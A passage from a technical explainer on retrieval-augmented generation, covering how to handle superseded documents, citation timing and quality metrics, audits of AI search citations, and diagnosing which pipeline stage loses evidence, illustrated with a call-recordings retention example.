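A validity record avoids this by storing when each rule starts and ends. Here is one for the original example:

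| Rule | Valid from | Valid until | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook: keep recordings for 24 months | 2023 | September 2026 | Memo |
| Memo: keep recordings for 12 months | September 2026 | No end date | – |
| Chat thread: keep recordings tied to open complaints | Date of the agreement | No end date | – |

The search then keeps a passage d only if the date that matters for the question, t, falls within its period:

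$$\text{from}(d) \le t < \text{until}(d)$$

A search for the rule as of December 2026 would return the memo and the chat thread, while a search for the rule as of 2024 would return the handbook page. *TimelyRAG* (2026) uses a softer version that combines similarity with a measure of how well the date of the question, or of an event it mentions, fits the period when a document applies.

The filter that removes old versions should run during the first-stage search. If it runs afterwards and 95 of the 100 candidates are old versions, only five remain for the re-ranker, and the search may have missed the right document because it ranked 101st.

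In a test with questions about past and present laws, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) extracted a date from each question and searched only the provisions valid on that date. Searching by embeddings or through a table of contents gave similar results, and both beat every other method in the test. Accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter, so the period searched seems to have mattered more than the search method.

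Ideally, the record should cover individual rules as well as whole documents. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 can contain a fact that remained true until 2022. The handbook page might also explain how to request a copy of a recording, and marking the whole page as superseded would hide that advice too.

A person or program has to record when each fact is valid, but documents seldom state when their rules end. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that stores facts and their sources in a database, records a period only when the text gives one. It discards vague expressions such as "later" and treats a fact with no stated period as always valid. If a later document contradicts an earlier one, the system marks the earlier fact as superseded but keeps it so that users can still ask about the past.

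"Later" here refers to the order in which the team feeds documents to the system. If the team set that order by last-modified date, correcting a typo on the handbook page could make the system mark the memo as superseded. A company could reduce such mistakes by asking whoever writes a new rule which document it replaces. A language model could suggest likely matches for a person to confirm.

Methods that use dates also depend on accurate records. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that weights similarity and recency equally and gives a small bonus to text that says it replaces something. With this re-ranker and correct dates, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on legal questions, it fell from 64% to 54%, so most of the problem remained. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document,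 which was worse than using similarity alone. A strict validity filter would be just as vulnerable, because a wrong end date would make it remove a valid rule completely.

### Why tests use a frozen snapshot

A live assistant needs current documents, but comparing two pipelines requires a fixed set. If a team tests a new re-ranker in October and compares its score with one from August, and the index changed in between, the team can't tell whether the re-ranker or the documents caused the difference. Running both tests on a frozen snapshot, a saved copy of the documents that nobody updates, removes that uncertainty.

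The copy should include the original files, the chunks, their metadata and the version of the embedding model. The test should also fix the date on which each question is supposedly asked, because a prompt that inserts today's date could change the right answer while the documents stay the same. Links to web pages aren't enough. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official sources for their 87 medical questions automatically, they could save only 39.

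The disadvantage is that the test itself becomes outdated. An answer key from August 2026 would still list "24 months" for call recordings. A team that used it to choose its next re-ranker on a current index would penalise every pipeline that found the memo. Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by keeping their published test set unchanged and putting later corrections in a new, numbered version with a list of changes. Ouyang and colleagues update their questions every month but keep each old answer and mark it as outdated.

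A frozen test also can't detect that a document never reached the live index, because the test uses a fixed snapshot. *FRESCO* has the same limit, since every question comes with a passage that contains the current answer. A team therefore needs a second, smaller test on the live system, with questions about rules that changed in the past few weeks.

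## Writing the answer and losing track of sources

The generator works from a synthesis prompt, which contains instructions, the question and the passages that survived filtering, each with a label. For the call-recordings question, it might be:

> Answer the question using only the passages below. After each statement, give the label of the passage that supports it. If passages disagree, follow the rule now in force and mention the disagreement. If they don't answer the question, reply that you don't know.
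>
> Question: How long do we keep call recordings?
>
> A. Staff handbook, 2023: "We keep call recordings for 24 months."
>
> B. Memo on call recordings, September 2026: "The period is now 12 months."
>
> C. Chat thread with the legal team: "Keep recordings tied to an open complaint until the complaint closes."

A good answer would be "The company keeps call recordings for 12 months (B), except those tied to an open complaint, which it keeps until the complaint closes (C). The 2023 handbook still gives 24 months (A)."

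The generator writes this answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, and it produces the labels the same way as the words. A program then turns each label into a link. It can reject a label that matches no passage, such as F, but it can't check from the label whether passage B gives a period of 12 months. If the model had put (A) after "12 months", the answer would look just as well sourced.

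### Citing while writing or afterwards

The simplest way to get a model to cite its sources is to use the prompt to ask for labels. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this method takes only one pass through the model but depends on how well the model follows the requested format.

The second way is to add citations after the model has written a draft. A program splits the draft into claims, searches for passages that match each claim, and attaches the best one. Some methods instead trace a claim back through the model's internal signals, such as its attention weights. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that rely on outside documents retrieve them before the model writes, and 18% look for them afterwards.

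Adding citations after the draft is written works with any model and can find sources for sentences that the generator would have left uncited. But the search starts from a finished sentence and looks for a passage that agrees with it. If the draft gives the period as 24 months, the program will find and cite the handbook page.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four test sets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer. Correctness combines citation precision and recall, both defined later in this section.

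| Test set | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (claims to fact-check) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Two annotators also checked samples of the answers and found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of those with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and during writing when precision matters most.

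The results are hard to apply directly because the two sides differed not only in timing but also in the programs and search steps they used. The coverage figures are also puzzling. A correctness of 94% on FEVER requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage was only 27%, and the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words. Giving the model retrieved passages had a clearer effect, raising the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77% on FEVER.

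### Quoting first: Ai2 Scholar QA

In the third approach, a language model picks out quotations before anything is written, and the answer draws on those. Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI that answers questions about scientific papers, works this way. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, describe a version that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. A language model rewrites the question for two different searches and extracts any limits on year, venue or field.
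2. One search returns up to 256 passages from an index of 11.7 million full papers. The other returns up to 20 abstracts.
3. A cross-encoder re-ranks these and keeps the best 50.
4. For each paper, the program joins the surviving passages to the abstract. The language model copies out the parts that help to answer the question, word for word, or discards the paper.
5. The model plans the sections of the answer without using the quotations, then assigns quotations to each section.
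6. It writes one section at a time from the question, the assigned quotations and the sections before it, and cites a source for each claim.

The reader can click on a citation to see the excerpts behind it. Because step 4 handles each paper separately, every quotation has one known source. A program can also check a quotation by searching the paper for its exact words, which doesn't work for a paraphrase.

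Because the sections are planned without the quotations, some may receive none. The model writes those sections from what it learned in training and cites "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues allowed this because an earlier version could use only the quotations and, when the search had found little, tended to discuss them instead of answering the question. The label lets readers see that a statement has no source, but the model chooses when to apply it and can leave it off.

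On 100 computer science questions, Scholar QA scored 48.1 out of 100 for citations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.1 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rival called STORM scored 40.2, and three others scored about 25. GPT-4o judged whether the cited excerpts supported each sentence. Every sentence counted as a claim, including ones that may not have needed a source, which probably lowered all the scores.

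Users rated the tool positively 85% of the time. Among 383 neutral or negative comments, wrong or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for more detail. Even an accurate quotation may not support the sentence the model builds on it. One user pointed out that a source cited for a statement about rats was about rabbits.

### How "12 months" can lose its source

The link between a claim and its source can break long before the generator starts writing. The table follows the claim "12 months" through five steps, any of which could go wrong.

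| Step | What happens | What the answer cites |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | The chunk keeps "The period is now 12 months" but loses the memo's title and date | "scan_0417.pdf", with no date |
| Removing duplicates | An email repeats the memo word for word, and the program keeps only the email | The email |
| Summarising | A model condenses the memo and the chat thread into "12 months, longer for complaints" | The summary, or both documents |
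| Writing | One sentence combines the two rules and has both labels at the end | Both documents for both rules |
| Choosing a source | A staff newsletter reports the change and ranks above the memo | The newsletter |

A pipeline can prevent most of these losses by giving each passage an identifier that records its document, version and position. A program should carry this identifier from stage to stage, because a language model might drop or change it. When the program merges duplicates, it can keep the identifiers of all the copies.

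It should also record that they are copies, since an answer that cites both the memo and the email could suggest that two separate sources agree. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns that research papers aren't independent evidence if they analyse the same dataset.

A summary written before the final answer can hide differences between kinds of sources. The same paper lists what a summary of research should keep apart, including direct observations, the researchers' interpretations, results that others have reproduced, and the reviewing system's own conclusions. In the example, the 12-month period is a formal rule and the exception comes from an agreement in a chat thread, but "12 months, longer for complaints" presents them as equally official. Even if the program attaches both sources to the summary, a reader has to open both to see which supports which part.

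The newsletter is a secondary source, since it reports a decision made in the memo. An automatic citation check would pass it because it supports the claim. But the newsletter might leave out the rule's effective date or get it wrong, and nobody is likely to correct it later. Research papers cause the same problem when their introductions describe other people's findings. Scholar QA partly deals with this by looking up papers named inside a quotation and giving the model their abstracts, so the answer can cite the original. But an abstract is often too short to include the conditions under which a finding holds.

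### Citation precision and recall

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe two standard measures of citation quality. Precision falls when an answer includes citations that don't support its statements, and recall falls when statements lack support:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

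$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Suppose the assistant gives this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps call recordings for 12 months. | Memo, handbook page, staff guide | Memo |
| It keeps those tied to an open complaint until the complaint closes. | Chat thread | Chat thread |
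| The staff handbook gives a period of 24 months. | Handbook page | Handbook page |
| Staff have to delete older recordings themselves. | None | None |

Three of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 60%. Three of the four sentences have support, so recall is 75%. Citing only the memo would have raised precision to 100% but lowered recall to 25%. Leaving out the last sentence would have raised recall to 100% and improved the answer, since nothing in the context supports that sentence.

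Both scores can be perfect even when the answer is wrong. "The company keeps call recordings for 24 months", with a citation to the handbook page, has 100% precision and recall. The scores also give trivial and important statements equal weight. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months", the fact the user wanted.

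Definitions vary between papers. Saxena and colleagues measure recall against a list of expected citations, so their method can penalise an answer for citing a good source that isn't on the list.

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. *GANDR* (2026) compared such a checker's verdicts on 148 claims from legal answers with those of two annotators trained in law. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators considered faulty, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. But the sample contained equal numbers of each of the checker's four verdicts, so it had flagged three-quarters of the claims. In ordinary answers, most claims would probably pass, and the checker would then miss a larger share of the faulty ones. It also can't flag a claim that it failed to extract from the answer.

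### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful if the passage was also in the context and influenced what the model wrote.

A language model learns in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If a document in the context also states this, the model might generate the answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. The citation is correct, but the answer would have been the same without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If the model instead cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both post-rationalised and incorrect.

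By this definition, adding citations afterwards is unfaithful by design, because the search for sources plays no part in writing the answer. Citations added during writing may be faithful, and the researchers tested how often they aren't:

1. Command R+, a model from the company Cohere with special training for RAG, answered questions that people had typed into Google. It received five Wikipedia passages for each question and cited them as it wrote.
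2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
3. They ran the question again with the altered document in the context and recorded whether the model cited that document for the phrase.

The bare phrase doesn't state a fact, so a model that relied on what the documents state should have no reason to cite the altered document.

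| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had rated relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These results suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from a test designed to mislead the model, so it isn't the rate for ordinary answers. A passage about large penguins with "Emperor penguin" at the end could also be read as weak support. The experiment tested only a compressed version of one 2024 model.

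A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and compare the answers. Jain and Vedam (2026) did this in *CUE-R* with Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2, using questions that require combining facts. Removing a supporting passage, or replacing it with an unhelpful one on the same topic, made the answers substantially less accurate. Adding a second copy of a supporting passage often left the answer unchanged but affected the model's stated confidence. Removing both supporting passages harmed the answers far more than removing either one, so testing passages one at a time can underestimate how much a model relies on them.

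A correct citation is usually enough for a reader who wants to check a claim. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the documents. If the model answers from memory and cites the handbook without using it, updating the handbook won't change the answer. Answering from memory is less likely with a company's private rules, but the model could still take "12 months" from the memo and cite the newsletter.

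### Which documents get the credit

Attribution bias is a tendency to credit some groups of documents more than their contribution justifies. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, compare each group's share of three things:

- Exposure is its share of the documents that the generator receives.
- Utility is its share of the total gain in accuracy from single documents, with harmful documents counting as zero.
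- Attribution is its share of the documents that support the generated text, according to a small language model. This doesn't depend on which sources the answer cites.

Comparing a source type's share at each stage can help locate a bias. In the earlier invented example, chat threads supplied 20% of the useful evidence but only 10% of the context. If they supported 4% of the statements in the answers, the stages before generation would have halved their share, and the generator would have more than halved it again.

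The researchers used Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history, grouped by popularity, topic age, article age and first letter of the title. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B generated either an article from its title or a title from its article, with ten retrieved documents as context. The accuracy score measured how closely the generated text matched the original.

Retrieval raised average accuracy but usually widened the gap between the most and least accurate groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles with BM25 as the retriever, the gap between popularity groups grew from 8.3 points to 20.8. Some of that increase may be noise, because the gap also grew, from 4.0 points to 11.0, when titles were grouped by first letter, which shouldn't affect accuracy. The geography test had only 144 questions, divided among four groups in each category.

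Groups with more exposure, utility and attribution sometimes had more accurate answers and sometimes less accurate ones. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups that started with poor answers had more room to improve. But each correlation compares only four groups, so a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would appear by chance one time in twelve. The study shows that accuracy can differ between groups, but it gives little evidence about whether attribution causes the difference.

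### Audits of AI search engines

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early test of citation errors in commercial AI search tools. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

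The researchers had chosen excerpts whose originals appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Even so, the tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones, and a licensing deal between an AI company and a publisher didn't guarantee accurate citations. The test measured whether a tool could trace a text to its source, not whether it could support the claims in an answer.

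The widely quoted finding that nearly one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. Over 40 days from 13 March 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages that its overview cited. It found that 11.0% lacked support:

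- For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

People who checked a sample of 100 verdicts agreed with 98. The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the researchers copied it. But the method accepted support from any page the overview cited, even one attached to a different sentence.

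Another analysis from 2026, by the AI company Oumi, seems much more negative. It found that AI Overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten but that about half contained facts their sources didn't support. According to The Decoder, the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of correct answers when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 56% after it switched to Gemini 3. Google objected that the benchmark behind the analysis contains errors, TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports. Errors in an answer key would mainly affect the accuracy figure, since checking support means comparing an answer with the pages it links to.

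Most of the difference between 11% and 56% may arise because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole answers. Overviews in the study by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 claims on average, and 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%.

The third audit is harder to reconcile. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of the cited statements that it could test. The checker was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for that and estimated the true figure at 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

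Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were more complex than those in the earlier study and that the two studies used different checkers. The focus on health doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category, although it contained only 74 overviews. Splitting an answer into small facts probably also produces a higher rate than judging whole statements, because one unsupported detail can make a whole statement count as unsupported.

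The same audit compared the overviews with checklists that physicians had written for each question. Overviews whose statements had better support were no more accurate or complete (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the checklist points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. One possible explanation is post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from memory and then finds pages that roughly fit. Another is that the cited pages were outdated or incomplete. The researchers couldn't tell which was right because they had no version of the system without retrieval for comparison.

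### Does a compiled wiki cite better?

Some developers have a language model turn the documents into a wiki in advance. An agent then answers each question by browsing the wiki instead of searching through raw passages. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared this design with a RAG pipeline that searched once per question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both systems' answers to 13 questions about 24 research papers.

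Cochran preregistered the comparison, which means publishing the predictions and scoring rules in advance, although the wiki system's run began 77 minutes before the registration. One prediction was that RAG would be at least as well grounded in its sources as the wiki on three single-fact questions. The result met this prediction, with RAG ahead by an average of 0.67 points on a ten-point scale. But one of the two AI judges put the wiki ahead, and across all the questions the judges' rankings for grounding were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04).

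Cochran later added a claim-by-claim check of citations that was not in the preregistered plan. Using the full cited passages, the check found support for 53.8% of RAG's cited claims and 41.5% of the wiki's. An earlier run had favored the wiki, 40.2% to 18.9%, but its script had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of RAG's 132 claims and none of the wiki's.

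The corrected checker wasn't reliable either, since it agreed with two human annotators on only 65 to 69 of 100 sampled claims. Both annotators found support for 78% of RAG's claims. One found support for 78% of the wiki's claims and the other for 86%. Cochran concludes that the analysis doesn't establish an advantage for the wiki.

The wiki was much better at connecting findings from different papers, but it used about 21 times as many tokens per question. A version of RAG that split each question into smaller ones closed most of the gap while using fewer tokens than the wiki.

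The wiki's citations also point to its own pages instead of the papers. A claim can match a wiki page even if the model misread the paper when it wrote that page, and Cochran didn't measure how often this happened. If a company compiled its rules into a wiki page that gave 12 months and left out the exception for open complaints, an answer citing that page would pass every citation check. To find the mistake, a reader would need links from the wiki page back to the memo and the chat thread.

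## How errors combine and how to find the faulty stage

Small losses at each stage can combine into a large one. Suppose the evidence for a question has a 95% chance of surviving indexing and a 90% chance of surviving each of first-stage retrieval, re-ranking and filtering. The chance that it reaches the generator is:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.69$$

About 61 of 200 questions would lose their evidence before it reached the generator. Making one of the 90% stages perfect would raise the share of questions that keep their evidence only from about 69% to 77%. The call-recordings question needs two passages, the memo and the chat thread. If their losses were independent, both would reach the generator 48% of the time.

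### Why real stages are not independent

Multiplying the rates is right only if each was measured on the passages that the earlier stages kept. A team that tests each stage separately, on all the relevant passages, doesn't know how much the losses overlap. With the same four rates, overall survival could be as low as 65% if each stage lost different passages, or as high as 90% if the losses overlapped as much as possible.

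Some passages are likely to fail at more than one stage, because the same defect can affect several stages. The scanning errors in the memo, for example, lower its score in keyword search, dense search and re-ranking. When most losses have a cause like this, a better re-ranker saves few passages, because search has already dropped most of those it could help.

A later stage can also hide an earlier fault. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) labelled the faulty stages in 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, but more than a third of those runs still gave a correct answer. For example, a chatbot can use its training to explain what GDPR stands for even if the search missed the definition.

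Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault in a stage before the generator. Those faults didn't necessarily cause the wrong answers, but a team that examined only the generator would have missed them.

### Why separate improvements don't add up

The gains from different improvements can overlap too. Levy and colleagues measured this with their test framework, LASAGNA, by varying eight parts of a pipeline, from the embedding model to the final checks. These parts allowed 30,720 combinations. They ran 167 of them, chosen to estimate the effect of each choice with a statistical model, and added 138 configurations in 24 narrower experiments. They also tested four complete pipelines on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents.

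The three changes that helped retrieval most were adding a cross-encoder, turning off a step that penalises passages for resembling each other, and adding a note about the source document to each chunk. Together they were predicted to raise nDCG@10 by 46.6%, from 0.41 to about 0.60, but they raised it by only 17.2%, to about 0.48. In 17 such comparisons, the actual gain was between 7% and 72% smaller than predicted, with a median shortfall of 41%.

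Besides the overlap between the re-ranker and another change, two causes probably contributed to the shortfall. The largest of many measured gains tend to be overestimates, especially with only 93 test questions. The combined pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, including how it split documents.

The choices that helped retrieval were mostly different from those that helped faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. The embedding model and the notes added to chunks mattered most for retrieval, but each accounted for less than 2% of the variation in faithfulness. Rewriting the question and having a language model check the evidence mattered most for faithfulness, each accounting for about 22% of the variation. Across matched configurations, the two scores had almost no correlation (−0.01). They can differ because an assistant that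 answers "24 months" from the handbook page is faithful to its context even if the search missed the memo.

Gains in faithfulness did roughly add up, with a predicted improvement of 28% and an actual one of 32%. Interactions between pairs of choices explained less than 20% of the variation in faithfulness, which was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The evidence that gains fail to add up therefore comes from retrieval.

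The best pipeline also changed as the collection grew. STANDARD gave the best rankings with 5,000 and 15,000 documents. BALANCED, a more elaborate pipeline, led from 25,000 onwards, and its nDCG@10 was 13.7% higher than STANDARD's at 200,000. The leads at 25,000 and 100,000 were too uncertain to count as evidence on their own, but the result at 200,000 is a good reason to test on a collection of realistic size.

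The main weakness is the small number of questions. The researchers planned 2,300 per configuration but used 93 for retrieval and 56 for written answers. The faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.1 both wrote the answers and scored them, and its scores for 220 examples correlated at only 0.44 with those from Claude Opus 4.7. Another judge ranked the four complete pipelines in the same order as GPT-5.1, so the comparisons between pipelines are more reliable than the scores themselves.

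### Following a passage through the pipeline

To find the faulty stage, a team needs a question whose supporting passages it already knows, and a log of which passages entered and left each stage. It can then check each supporting passage in order:

1. **Corpus snapshot.** Look for the passage in the stored chunks. If it is missing or unreadable, the fault lies in copying, parsing or chunking.
2. **Candidate set.** If the index has the passage but the candidate set doesn't, first-stage retrieval lost it. A damaged chunk may be the underlying cause.
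3. **Re-ranked list.** If the passage is a candidate but falls below the cut-off, the re-ranker lost it.
4. **Context.** If the passage survives re-ranking but doesn't reach the generator, the filter or the packing step removed it.
5. **Answer.** If all the evidence is in the context and the answer is still wrong, the generator is at fault.

The next test is to insert the missing passage into the context by hand, change nothing else and generate the answer again. A right answer means that the generator can use the passage when it receives it, while a wrong one means that the generator has a separate problem that repairing the search wouldn't fix. The team should run the test several times with the passage in different positions, because the order of passages affects the answer and answers can vary between runs. It should also test both the stored chunk and a clean copy of the text. If only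 the clean copy works, the scanning errors are harming the generator as well as the search.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports this test on a system for retail companies. The system answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly when it was given the right evidence for every step, so nearly all of its errors came from failing to find the evidence. Giving it only the right search plan, or only the right answers to the intermediate steps, also helped in most cases.

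A similar comparison can distinguish a poor candidate set from a poor ranking. In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, Dallaire (2025) calculates the best score any ordering of the candidates could reach, then divides the actual ranking's score by it. Suppose a question has four useful passages and the context holds five passages. If only two of the useful passages are candidates, even a perfect re-ranker can deliver only half of them, so the team should improve the search. If all four are candidates but only two reach the top five, the team should improve the ranking.

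The first loss in the log may not be the only one. Here is the check for the two documents needed to answer the call-recordings question:

| Check | Memo (12 months) | Chat thread (open complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| In the index | Yes, with scanning errors | Yes |
| Among the 100 candidates | No, in about 140th place | Yes |
| In the re-ranked top ten | Never reached this stage | Yes |
| In the context | Never reached this stage | No, the filter dropped it |

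Parsing the memo again would probably change the answer from "24 months" to "12 months", but the filter would still remove the exception. The team could discover this before working on the parser by inserting the memo alone, and then both documents, into the context. If the answer was still "24 months" with both documents present, the team could remove the handbook page. If the answer then changed to "12 months", the generator had been using the old rule instead of the new one.

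A team can also test its diagnosis by planting a fault, so that it knows where the fault began. In a log alone, a late search with poor results looks the same whether it caused a wrong answer, resulted from an earlier mistake, or did no harm. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) plants faults in agents that search in several steps. It damages the evidence at one step, for instance by emptying the search results or adding outdated passages, and lets the agent continue from there.

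### Counting failures by stage

Repeating these checks over a few hundred questions shows which stage to repair first. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* did this with 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It records a retrieval failure when no retrieved chunk comes from the right paragraph, a packing failure when the context lacks the answer, and a generation failure when the context contains the answer but the generator answers incorrectly.

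Indexing lost some answers before any search took place. With 80-token chunks, 23 of the 500 answers were missing from the index, because chunking had split them or a clean-up rule had deleted the fragment. With 140-token chunks, 3 were missing. The table shows how the results changed as the pipeline retrieved more chunks, averaged over the chunk sizes.

| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer in context | Exact answer given |
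|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

With three chunks, the context lacked the answer for 25.1% of questions. The search had already missed the right paragraph for 22.2%, so packing caused only about 3 points of the loss. Going from three chunks to five put the answer into the context for about 23 more questions, but the generator answered about 57 fewer questions exactly right.

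The study suggests that extra text distracted the generator or exceeded its input limit. The second explanation looks likely. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022 with a 512-token limit, and the prompt put the question after the chunks. With five chunks, the input averaged 470 tokens, so the longest prompts may have lost part of the question. A current generator wouldn't have this problem, so the peak at three chunks doesn't indicate how many passages to use today.

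Larger models can also answer wrongly when they have been given the evidence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how information moved through two 8-billion-parameter models as they answered questions that combine several facts. When the models were right, the evidence passed through more intermediate steps and more of the processing took place in the middle layers. More of it took place in the early layers when they were wrong, which the researchers interpret as matching the surface of the text without connecting it properly to the question.

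Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, divide failures more finely, into 16 types across four stages. Their pipeline got 832 of 3,108 questions about invented companies, court cases and medical records wrong. Three types accounted for almost three-quarters of the errors:

- In 229 cases, the search missed a relevant chunk, often because a question named two companies and all the top results were about one.
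- In 207 cases, chunking had separated a statement from the words that gave it meaning. One chunk explained why "the country" has so many typhoons but didn't name the Philippines.
- In 178 cases, the generator misread what it received, for example by mixing up two defendants.

Only 34 of the errors were fabrications. The researchers then split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more chunks, and passed more of them to the generator.

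| Stage at fault | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Re-ranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Generation errors rose slightly even though total errors fell by more than a third. Some questions that used to fail at an earlier stage probably now reach the generator with their evidence and fail there. A stage's error count depends on the stages before it, so a team should recount errors after each repair.

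These counts are approximate because a program assigned each error to a stage. It compared how much of the known evidence remained after each step and used a language model to recognise chunking errors. On 377 errors that people had also labelled, its choice of stage matched theirs only 57.8% of the time. It attributed 122 of these errors to the generator, while people attributed 93.

Thresholds can cause such mistakes. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool that assigns each wrong answer a single main cause, counts retrieval as successful if at least 70% of the evidence sentences are among the re-ranked passages. Its developers chose this figure because systems often answer correctly with partial evidence. But if an answer needs four sentences and only the one stating an exception to a rule is missing, 75% of the evidence is present, so the tool will attribute the error to a later stage. For rules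 with exceptions, a team should require all the evidence.

Leung and colleagues also leave out faults in the documents themselves. If the memo never reached the collection, their scheme would have no suitable category for the answer "24 months".

### Tests for each distortion

Following passages through the stages shows where evidence disappears, but each of the three distortions needs a further test.

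To find which stage over-prioritises some sources, the team compares each source's share of the passages after every stage with its share of the useful evidence. Suppose chat threads supply 20% of the useful evidence but make up 19% of the candidate sets, 17% of the re-ranked lists and 10% of the contexts. The filter is then probably the main cause. To check, the team can rewrite a few of the threads the filter dropped as tidy memos with the same facts and run it again. If the filter now keeps them, the style or source type made the difference.

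The test for superseded documents uses pairs of old and new documents about the same rule. The generator answers each question with only the new document, then with both, in each order. If it answers "12 months" from the new memo alone but "24 months" when the old handbook page is included, it fails to choose the current rule. The same pairs can test how the re-ranker orders old and new documents, as in *FRESCO*. A third check is whether the live index contains the new document. The test set should also include old rules that still apply, because otherwise a pipeline that always prefers recent documents would get a perfect score.

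To detect lost attribution, a reviewer can check the citations claim by claim, which gives citation precision and recall. An outdated or secondary source can pass this check, so the reviewer also has to confirm that each cited document is the original source and still in force. If a claim cites a summary or a newsletter, the reviewer should be able to find in the log which stage dropped the original.

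Fifty examples of each kind are enough to find a serious fault but too few to compare two similar pipelines. If a pipeline gets half of 50 pairs right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

### Looking for gaps without an answer key

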